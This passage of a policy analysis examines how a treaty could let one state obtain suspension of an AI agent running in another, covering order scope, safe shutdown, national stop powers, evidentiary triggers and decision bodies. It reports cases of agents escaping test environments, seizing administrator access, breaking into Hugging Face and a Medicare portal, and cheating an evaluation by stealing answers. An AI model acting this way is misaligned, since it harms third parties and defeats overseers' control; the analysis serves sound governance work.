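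No order can suspend openly released weights everywhere, a limit that Scher and colleagues accept. Developers might one day build models that run only on particular hardware, but Barnett and colleagues give both that idea and restrictions on consumer computers their lowest rating for readiness. B could slow the model's spread by making a download site remove the file. Perez found no law aimed at the sites that distribute models. B could also halt the copies running on machines it has identified. A treaty should therefore require B to suspend a particular deployment of an open model. If it required B to suspend the model itself, B would be in breach as soon as somebody ran a copy on a home computer.

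### A narrow object and a safe end state

Perez argues that an emergency order should identify the activity to be stopped and limit disruption to other users. Precision also matters legally in an international clause, because B's consent covers only what the clause describes. It also helps the operator know when it has complied. An order could name the model and its version, the accounts or machines, the prohibited activity, and any copies it covers. If A knows only the network addresses, it could start with the machines at those addresses and ask for a wider order when investigators find the account that uses them.

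An order that is too narrow may miss the agent, which may already be running somewhere else. The clause could extend an order to the same agent on new accounts and machines in B, without a fresh request and without affecting other customers. It would then need a test for whether two copies count as the same agent, such as whether they share credentials or communicate with each other.

The order must also specify what state the operator should leave the system in, because an abrupt stop can itself cause harm. A refinery, for example, holds material under heat and pressure, and a sudden loss of power can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. American safety rules therefore require written shutdown procedures and qualified operators. Suspending an AI agent can similarly leave behind scheduled tasks, unsent messages, pending payments and half-changed records.

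Sometimes the worst harm continues after the halt. Perez imagines an energy-allocation agent that diverts so much power to its own computing that it takes down the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which need days to recover.

Existing law gives little help with this. The EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to "come to a halt in a safe state" but does not define that state, and Perez found no other instrument that specifies the order of steps in a stop. A few provisions are still useful. S.B. 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of its operation). Chinese rules that took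 effect the same month require a company that stops a human-like AI service over a major security threat to store the relevant records.

Under a workable definition, the agent in B might count as suspended once it can issue no new commands and the operator has revoked its credentials. The operator would also need to have cancelled the agent's pending tasks, or listed those it cannot cancel, and stored the weights and logs where the agent cannot alter them. Any essential service that relied on the agent would need to have a substitute in place.

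The order of these steps also matters. If the operator first spends an hour copying logs, the hospitals stay under attack for that hour, but if it shuts off the power first, there may be no logs left to copy. Cutting the agent's network connections first would usually avoid both problems, provided that nothing essential depends on them.

### From the treaty to the switch

A's request takes effect only if an official in B has the domestic power to order the halt and the operator has a working control to carry it out. Perez describes a common mismatch in which the body with legal authority lacks the technical means, while the people best placed to spot the danger have neither.

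Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the firms that manage domain names cooperated without legal powers to contain the Conficker worm, malicious software that spread from November 2008. They worked through a group convened by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. One participant said later that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An AI agent may likewise depend on a model company, a cloud company and several online services, each in a different country. Perez proposes that all of them agree on an interruption plan before deployment, and that an oversight agency have emergency power over the infrastructure firms.

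Attackers can also exploit a mechanism for stopping systems on request. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. A forged suspension request could shut down a competitor for a day. Operators in B should therefore obey only an authenticated order from a named office in their own government, even if the request began in A. The agent should have no part in checking whether the order is valid.

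The operator should then have to confirm that the system has stopped. The EU AI Act sets out who must notify whom after an incident but, on Perez's reading, never requires anyone to verify that the system is no longer running.

### Which link is usually missing

Perez tried to measure this with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The May 2026 snapshot contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez resolved the models' disagreements using rules fixed in advance and, in some cases, personal judgment. After removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

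In 972 of 1,213 cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Cases where a company withdrew its product after the harm was complete did not count as stops. Technical controls acting in real time stopped the system in only 32 of the other 241 cases. Companies withdrew systems in 76, public authorities intervened in 58, courts in 41 and infrastructure providers in 34.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, somebody had a way to stop it and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but not in place, because legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. On these numbers, B's first task would be to pass a law granting that authority.

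The pattern reverses for systems that act autonomously over many steps, which matter most for a suspension clause. Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 cases involving such systems. But 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents like the one in B. A self-driving car that fails to detect a lorry poses a different problem from a program that a cloud company could shut down, so these six cases are weak evidence of what the clause most needs.

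The study's database holds reported incidents, so it is unlikely to include cases where somebody quietly stopped a system before it did harm. The 80% is therefore a share of recorded harms and is weak evidence of how often people can stop AI systems in general. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

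The finding that most cases are legal gaps also depends on a coding rule. Perez classed harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Claude cites that rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 legal cases. The rule is defensible for deepfakes, but much of the apparent shortage of legal power therefore concerns taking down pictures rather than halting agents.

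### What host states can order

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop provisions in seven. Only three of the seven provide a way to halt a running system: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and the older of two Korean acts. None of the provisions in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips in them or the power supply.

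The sample of forty is uneven. Thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots, which have no obvious reason to contain an emergency power over data centres. A few of the enacted laws were not yet in force. Perez also left out laws that govern older activities, such as vehicle codes. A government might find a usable power in its electricity or telecommunications law, although Colgan and colleagues looked for one in the United States and found a gap.

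**European Union.** The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button for the people overseeing them, and no public authority may press it. A company using such a system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A national authority can order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling it. The authority sets the deadline for complying, which can be up to fifteen working days.

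For general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most agents, Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If B were a member state, this power would put strong pressure on the model's developer. It would also be imprecise, because it concerns the model's place on the European market. Using it could take the model from every European customer, and it is doubtful whether it would cover an agent running in a European data centre for a customer elsewhere.

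Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to what A needs. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. Under Article 12, the authorities may also require a temporary suspension "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems already in use when the law took effect, Article 35 also allows suspension for a risk of serious harm, before any incident, but only during a transition period of twelve months, or eighteen in health care, education and finance.

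**South Korea.** Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The locked hospitals would probably meet that test. But the science minister may only recommend that companies adopt the shutdown function, so a company could receive a binding request to use a function it was never required to build. Perez also doubts that a power shared by the whole central government, with no office responsible for it, would work in an emergency. The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation.

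Chinese regulators can order a generative AI service suspended if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Rules on human-like AI services require providers to limit or stop a service if they discover a major security threat. Perez considers these provisions tools of information control. Suspending a service can close it to the public but may leave the underlying system running.

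**United States.** No AI-specific law lets an official halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend an identified pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined incident. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July with one cosponsor, and it went to a subcommittee. As drafted, it covers the companies that operate the technology but not the cloud and computing firms they rely on. Because the incident must already have happened, an official who saw the agent preparing its attack could not yet use these powers.

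**United Kingdom.** The country had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

None of the binding provisions that Perez reprints mentions a request from a foreign government. Vietnam's law does not specify whether an incident counts as serious when all the victims are abroad, and Korea's does not specify whose lives it protects. A state that joined a suspension clause would therefore need to make the treaty request a ground for a domestic order and extend that order to cloud and data-centre companies, since A may find the machines in B long before anyone learns whose agent is running on them.

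## The evidence that triggers a suspension

Even if B passes such a law, its officials need to know what evidence obliges them to use it. Perez calls this the "epistemic trigger" of a stop. Perez's easiest case is the escalator, where anyone can see a passenger caught in the steps and anyone may press the button. An AI agent leaves most of its traces in computer logs, and several companies in several states may hold them. Hospitals in A can see the damage, but often only an operator in B can see which program is causing it.

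A treaty could define the trigger by a measurement, a listed event, a standard of judgement or a certificate from named experts. The sample wording for each does not come from an actual treaty.

### A measured threshold

> The host state shall suspend any system trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP that breaks into a defended network, without human help, in at least 20 of 100 trials of the test in Annex 1.

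A trigger based on the size of a training run and the result of a model test is fairly easy to check. Inspectors can estimate the size of the run from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the electricity they used. Any laboratory with access to the model can repeat the test, so one country's safety institute would not have to rely on another country's result.

Developers can get round both the compute count and the test score. Scholefield and colleagues report a disagreement over whether the count should cover only the main training run or also later refinement and the computing a model uses while it works. If only the main run counts, a developer could keep it small and use more computing afterwards. A developer could also train the model to do badly on the test in the annex.

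The system being tested may also cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host solutions to their tasks. If an agent gets its score by stealing the answers, the score is poor evidence of the skill being tested, though the theft is good evidence that the agent can attack real systems.

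Even an honest result can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti, who observes that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers to pause development, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon.

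Of the four triggers, a fixed computing limit goes out of date fastest, because developers can build more dangerous systems below the limit as algorithms improve. PauseAI's proposal also covers models expected to be more capable than GPT-4, a 2023 system that ordinary commercial products have long since surpassed. Miotti's treaty would have states review its limit at least once a year. Heim and Koessler, two researchers on computing thresholds, suggest a review every couple of months, which is too often for a treaty amendment that parliaments must ratify. The numbers would therefore have to be in an annex that a technical body can change.

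A threshold also measures what a system could do, while A's hospitals need a trigger for what the agent is doing now.

### A listed event

> A trigger event occurs when an AI system enters or disrupts, without the owner's permission, a computer system that provides health care, electricity, water or emergency services in another party's territory, or copies itself to machines its operator does not control.

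The best-known list of this kind comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading AI scientists from China and Western countries. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
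- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm"
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines

Most of these lines limit what a system is able to do, so they do not describe events. Read literally, the line on cyberattacks is crossed as soon as a system could carry out such an attack, and proving that would require the kind of test used for a measured threshold. A drafter who wants an event would have to replace "should be able to" with a description of something that happened. Words such as "unduly" and "serious" would also need definitions. The statement calls for methods to make the lines usable before there is a meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

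The victim can usually verify an event. If an AI system running in country B locks hospital records in country A, the hospitals know that somebody has locked them, and outside investigators can confirm it. Proving that an AI system did it, and which one, takes evidence from B. An operator could exploit this difficulty to avoid a suspension by claiming that a person had approved whatever the agent did, perhaps by ticking a box in its settings months earlier. A rival could also exploit it by staging a break-in with stolen credentials to get a competitor's system suspended.

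Triggers based on harm will stay relevant longer than those based on AI behaviour, because a hospital locked out of its computers will be as serious in ten years as it is now, while behaviour can become routine. Cloud software already copies itself to new machines when demand rises, and developers increasingly use AI systems to help build new ones. If the list treats all such copying and development as triggers, officials will learn to ignore it. The sample wording therefore covers only copies on machines outside the operator's control.

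### A standard of judgement

> A party may request suspension if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system threatens imminent and serious harm to life, health or essential services.

This wording covers attacks that nobody thought to list, and it resembles the South Korean test of imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A decision-maker has to judge what counts as "imminent" or "serious" in each case, because no instrument can verify either, and a reviewer can only ask later whether the decision was reasonable.

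That makes the standard easy to stretch. A could describe a threat to its software industry as a threat to essential services, and B could call every danger speculative until somebody is hurt. Even if both acted in good faith, they could still disagree. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government both knew of the same way to bypass a model's safeguards but disagreed about whether it justified suspending access.

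Treaties can keep using words such as "imminent", but their meaning has to change as AI systems get faster. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents went from running commands in one small part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. An official who reads "imminent" as "within the next few days" would act too late. Drafters could instead define harm as imminent if it is likely to happen before ordinary procedures could prevent it.

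### Certification by named experts

> A suspension is required when three of the five members of the Technical Panel certify in writing that an AI system outside its operator's control is causing, or is about to cause, a harm listed in Annex 2.

B can check within minutes whether a certificate carries three signatures, but whether the experts are right depends on what they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of the July incident from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier warning signs in May and June. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, six weeks after the intrusion ended. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop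 must be based on. A treaty panel would need the same right, as well as members on call at night.

A state can manipulate expert certification by appointing friendly experts, and a company can do so by withholding logs or sending too many to review. Many of the people who understand the newest systems work for the developers whose products the panel would examine. Certification stays useful longer than a fixed numerical threshold because experts can change their methods without amending the treaty. Their knowledge will become outdated, however, so long appointments are risky.

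Experts need to know what they are certifying. The sample ties their certificate to a list of harms, which is probably better than asking them whether a system is "dangerous".

### How much proof

Domestic legal systems use several standards of proof. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" lets police begin many inquiries and requires much less than an even chance that the suspicion is true. Civil cases usually use the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. American courts sometimes apply a stricter test, "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. International courts have no single standard, but in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity.

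A suspension is temporary and convicts nobody, so requiring the level of proof needed for a conviction would defeat its purpose. The right standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that a halt would cause if it is not. Halting does more good than harm on average when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

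Suppose a needed halt would prevent €1 million of damage. If wrongly blocking one customer's account costs €10,000, a probability of about 1% that the halt is needed is enough. If wrongly shutting down the whole data centre costs €5 million, officials should be more than 83% sure. The calculation is crude because it puts a price on patients' safety and treats both costs as known. Still, it supports writing two or three standards into the clause, with a low one for narrow halts and a much higher one for halts that cut off other people.

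The parties must also decide who bears the burden of proof. IDAIS would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. That suits licensing before training, when there is time to test. In an emergency, no developer can quickly prove that a system is harmless, so the same rule would let A obtain a suspension just by making an accusation. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

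Leaving the whole burden of proof on State A would be just as lopsided, since the operator in State B holds the logs. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, so the court allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. A suspension clause could also allow circumstantial evidence but set a lower standard of proof. State A would show facts that point to a machine in State B, and the operator would then have to produce its logs. The decision-maker could count a refusal against the operator.

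### What a positive test proves

When real emergencies are rare, officials can easily overestimate how reliable a good test's warnings are. Suppose a state's cyber agency receives 10,000 alerts about AI systems out of control, and 100 are real. Its test catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 95 real cases and 495 false alarms, so only about 16% of the flagged alerts would be real.

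- Of the 100 real cases, the test flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 false alarms, it flags 495.
- The agency now has 590 flagged cases, of which 95 are real. That is about 16%.

The test wrongly confirms only one false alarm in twenty, but false alarms are so common that most of its positive results are wrong. If B suspended a system after every positive result, about 84% of its suspensions would be mistaken, and someone would have to take responsibility for the resulting losses.

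The agency then runs a second test on the 590 cases. This test has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It flags about 90 of the 95 real cases and about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 78% of these 115 flagged cases are real.

The same result follows from the odds. They start at 1 to 99, and each positive test multiplies them by 19, because a test flags 95% of real cases and 5% of false ones. After two positive tests they are 361 to 99. A third independent positive test would raise the probability to nearly 99%, but every extra test misses some real emergencies. B catches about 90 of the 100 real emergencies with two tests and about 86 with three.

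In the earlier cost example, one positive test would justify blocking one account, but even two would fall slightly short of the 83% needed for the data centre.

Much of the gain disappears if the tests share a weakness. Two laboratories might read the same forged log, or use the same AI model to judge it. If the second test repeats every verdict of the first, the probability stays at 16%. Suppose instead that the second test still confirms 95% of the real cases but wrongly flags half of the false alarms that fooled the first. The probability then rises only to about 27%. If it wrongly flags a fifth of them, the probability rises to 48%. B therefore needs to know how often the second test clears cases that the first wrongly flagged, not just its overall accuracy.

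Secret intelligence carries an especially high risk that several sources will support the same false claim. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that four human sources had described mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq. The main source, a defector code-named Curveball, later admitted that he had made the story up, and American military intelligence had labelled another a fabricator before the speech. A trigger should therefore require different kinds of evidence, such as the victim's network records, the operator's logs and a technical examination of the agent's program.

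The share of alerts that are real matters as much as the accuracy of the test. If state A screens its alerts so well that 1 in 5 is real, an alert that tests positive has an 83% chance of being real. If A forwards everything and only 1 in 1,000 is real, that chance falls to about 2%. A treaty could require each state to publish how many of its past requests turned out to be justified, which would help other states estimate this share and discourage careless requests. The test's error rates in this example are assumed, and real ones would be hard to measure because there have been few genuine incidents to test against.

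### Evidence from secret sources

State A may know about the AI agent because its intelligence service has access to a network in State B. Handing over all its evidence would reveal that access, and State B might be angrier about the spying than about the agent.

The simplest solution is for A to give B enough information to find its own proof. A can send the network addresses, the times of the attacks and samples of the commands without explaining how it got them, and B's operator can look for the same traces in its logs. If the operator finds them, B no longer needs to trust A. Intelligence services already write some reports in two parts, one of which is a shorter version they can share with people who aren't allowed to know the source.

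Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations in much this way on 20 July, without either having to hand over its whole case file. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

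States could make such a comparison without disclosing even the credentials. State A would send a fingerprint of each credential, which is a short code calculated from it, and the operator would compare these with the fingerprints of its own credentials. This is safe for long random keys, but an outsider could discover an ordinary password by fingerprinting many guesses until one matched.

Some facts reveal their source however the requesting state words them. If only a bug planted inside one company's network could have recorded a command, quoting the command exposes the bug. A small group of cleared experts could instead read the original on the requesting state's premises and certify that it supports the request. They should also say whether the sources are independent of one another, which the state can reveal without naming them. The other state may reasonably refuse to shut down a data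 centre because of a certificate based on evidence it cannot examine, so a clause could accept secret evidence for a narrow suspension and require open evidence for a wider one.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, a state may request an inspection based on its own technical intelligence, on data that all parties can see from a shared sensor network, or on both. In the longer term, states could pool records of attacks by AI agents in a similar way. A state would then less often have to choose between protecting an intelligence source and proving its case.

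### The two cases of 2026

The triggers can be applied to two incidents from this year, one involving Hugging Face and the other the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and the Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament.

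| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the victim knew the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through OpenAI's internal software store | By 26 May | About 26 May, when one team saw instances of forbidden access | OpenAI's own systems |
| Agents gain administrator control of the store | 26 June | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | OpenAI's own systems |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
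| Agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | Email on 10 September, read on 11 September |

If Hugging Face and OpenAI had been in different countries, Hugging Face's government could have shown on 12 July that the attack met almost any standard of seriousness. The agents had stolen production credentials and were gaining control of whole clusters of machines. But the government would not have known where to send a request, because nobody yet knew that the attacker was an AI system at OpenAI. The agents also hid their route, probably without meaning to, by working through other companies' services.

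A threshold on model size would not have helped, because the research model that did most of the damage was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public. Any limit low enough to cover the research model would have covered the commercial product too. The research model differed in its training, which had made it unusually persistent and good at working with other agents. Certification by experts would have depended on logs that OpenAI's leaders had not yet connected to the attack.

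If the treaty's list of triggers had included an agent escaping its test environment, that trigger could have been met in time. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the staff who investigated linked the activity to ExploitGym and to agents using the software store to get around the network. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a second alert, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

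So the evidence existed six days before the attack, but only inside one company, and no foreign state had yet suffered anything that would give it a reason to ask for it. A list of triggers that included such precursors would produce many false alarms. OpenAI's report treats cheating on tests as a common problem, and most agents that try a forbidden tool never attack anybody. If every attempt had to be reported, far fewer than 1 in 100 reports would involve a real emergency. The finding of 5 July was much stronger evidence, because taking administrator control of a system outside the task is rarer and harder to explain innocently. A clause could make that a trigger for halting the test and notifying the host state.

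Earlier tracing would also have helped. The server name in Hugging Face's records might have pointed to OpenAI sooner if Hugging Face had had somebody to send it to. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. A treaty could require less evidence for an inquiry than for a halt, and an inquiry could require AI companies to check their logs against a victim's list within a day.

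A suspension would still have been useful after 13 July. On 19 July, agents were again breaking out of their containers and moving through OpenAI's systems. Agents running a different model had found signing keys left behind by the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests soon after investigating that day's alert, but did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

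An internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

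The break-in would have met a trigger for unauthorised access to a government system within the hour, but nobody noticed it at the time. OpenAI recorded it only after reviewing what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took another month to write to Services Australia, which runs the portal. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff read it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, so checking the facts took several days even with the operator's own account.

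Even if Canberra had known about the hack on the day, it probably should not have obtained a suspension. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and says the Medicare system itself was not compromised. A portal for aggregated statistics is hardly critical infrastructure, even if it carries the name of a national health scheme. The hack would also fail a test of "imminent and serious harm", unless the agent was still trying other sites. A trigger loose enough to cover this case would also cover much ordinary hacking.

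Prompt notice would still have been useful. The break-in came 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and an inquiry into one agent that ignored its limits might have led OpenAI to look at others. This is speculative, since the two incidents may have involved different models and teams.

Australia has drawn a similar lesson. According to Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns*, the government plans an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and it has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". How early such reports arrive will depend largely on when the deadline starts to run. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of the date by which it had recorded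 the break-in, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August, 58 days after the agent got in. For an earlier warning, the treaty would also have to require operators to monitor their agents' activity in real time.

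## Who decides: requesting state, host state or international body

Nobody disputed the facts of the Medicare break-in, because OpenAI itself reported it. In a live emergency, A would have suffered the damage, B's operator would have the logs, and the company might deny that its agent was involved. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence meets the treaty's trigger for suspension.

A treaty could leave that decision to B, or give it to A, to the technical staff of an international agency, to a council of governments or to a small group of neutral experts. No treaty has used any of these arrangements for an AI system, so the ratings below are inferences from how each decision-maker works elsewhere.

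| Who decides | Speed | Main risk of abuse | Access to the facts | Chance that B carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state, with a veto | Hours if it is willing, never if it is not | Shielding its own company | Best, since the machines are on its territory | Very high, because the order is its own |
| Requesting state, which answers afterwards | Minutes to hours | Halting a competitor | Sees the damage but rarely the machine | Low, unless B's law already makes the order binding |
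| Technical secretariat, for a short halt | Hours, if someone is on duty | Pressure from large funders | Whatever states and operators send it | Fair, because the halt is short |
| Political council | Days | Voting by alliance | Second-hand | Good after a lopsided vote, poor after a close one |
| Neutral experts | About a day with a standing panel, months without one | Friendly appointments | Good, if they can demand logs | Fair, if both sides chose them |

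### One state decides

If the host state keeps a veto, the requesting state gains little unless the host must also answer quickly and give reasons. There are still good grounds for a veto, because the host's officials may know that the data centre also handles ambulance calls, which neither the requesting state nor an international body would know. But a government protecting a favoured company can cite the same concern, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

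Letting A decide is much faster. The European Union has such a rule for terrorist content online. An authority in one member state can order a hosting company established in another to remove a post within one hour. The company's home state gets a copy and has 72 hours to annul the order if it seriously breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. Under a similar rule for the hospitals, A's order would go straight to the data centre in B, and B could cancel it up to three days later.

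But EU members share a court and a large body of law, and a wrongly deleted post can go back online with little harm done. A and B may have no court in common. A may also have a company that would profit if C's product disappeared for a week, and A would be judging its own evidence. Allowing a state to act first and justify the action later, as MIRI's "Protective Actions" do, is easier to defend when the action is small and easy to undo.

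### Technical staff and neutral experts

A secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organisation, could keep an officer on duty at night, but ordering a halt would be an unusually strong power for a secretariat. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, has inspectors, laboratories and a situation centre that supports its teams around the clock. Yet its secretariat cannot start an investigation unless a member state asks for one, even when there are credible allegations of chemical attacks, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

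States can also pressure a secretariat without voting, by withholding dues. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. The OPCW had used up an €8 million reserve and planned to pause operations in December. Washington may not have meant to influence any particular case, but an AI agency that drew much of its money from the home state of the largest developers would have to consider its budget each time it halted one of their systems. Collecting several years' funding in advance would reduce this problem.

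Neutral experts can be quick or very slow, depending on what the parties arranged beforehand. At the Olympic Games, the Court of Arbitration for Sport keeps arbitrators on call who normally rule within 24 hours, because an athlete's race may be the next day. Under the Indus Waters Treaty, India and Pakistan can refer technical disputes over dams to a neutral expert, who took from May 2005 to February 2007 in the Baglihar case. That was reasonable for a dam, but an AI clause would need an arrangement like the Olympic one, with experts already appointed, cleared to see secret evidence and available at any hour.

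An expert panel is also better suited to technical questions than to political ones. Engineers can judge whether an agent controls a machine it should not control. Whether protecting hospitals in state A justifies cutting off a thousand businesses in state B is a political judgement, and a government that loses on that question will challenge the panel's democratic legitimacy.

### Red lights and green lights

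Councils of governments have the most detailed rules to copy. Under a red-light rule, an action goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it, while under a green-light rule it goes ahead only if enough members vote in favour. One arms-control treaty uses a red-light rule for surprise inspections, and another uses a green-light rule.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses the red-light rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Any party can request an inspection of any place on another party's territory. It sends the request to the 41-member council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required details, helps to correct it if necessary and starts preparing a team. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority of all its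 members. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, so doubts about the evidence are not enough. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state takes part in the decision, and the council's discussions may not delay the team.

The inspected state has no veto, though it can protect secrets unrelated to the convention. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. An annex on verification then gives it up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let the team inside the agreed perimeter. Most of the delay can come from this access period, so a clause that copied only the council's 12-hour deadline would not account for it.

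The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* uses a green-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours of receiving the request. Meanwhile, the Director-General passes the request to the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation within 72 hours. If the council approves, the inspection team must arrive within six days of the council receiving the request.

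Negotiators argued over those numbers for a long time. *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes two camps. One wanted inspections to proceed automatically unless the council voted against them in time. The other wanted the council to vote in favour first, and some of its members wanted to require a two-thirds majority. The negotiators compromised on thirty votes, which allowed them to finish the treaty.

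The negotiators also disagreed about whether the council should wait for the accused state's explanation. They decided that the state should give it while the council deliberates. FAS points out that if the state stalls, the council may approve an inspection that a prompt answer would have made unnecessary. The same arrangement would suit an AI clause because B's operator would have good reason to send its logs early.

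### The same votes, different results

Suppose a council of 41 members considers an inspection. Twenty are in favour, 10 are against, and 11 say nothing because they are undecided, absent or unwilling to offend anyone.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members oppose it | 31 against | Goes ahead, since only 10 are against |
| Needs three-fifths of all members | 25 for | Stops, five votes short |
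| Needs a majority of all members | 21 for | Stops, one vote short |
| Needs a majority of those voting | 16 of the 30 votes cast | Goes ahead |

Three-quarters of 41 is 30.75, so 31 members would have to oppose the inspection to stop it. Even if all 11 silent members voted no, only 21 would be opposed. Three-fifths of 41 is 24.6, so approval would take 25 votes, and the 20 supporters would fall short although they outnumber the opponents two to one. The test-ban treaty requires 30 votes out of 51, or about 59%, which is nearly three-fifths.

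Members that stay silent help the state requesting the inspection under the chemical weapons rule, but help the host under the three-fifths rule. Many governments would prefer to stay silent when two powerful states are quarrelling, so whether an inspection goes ahead by default may matter more than the exact majority required.

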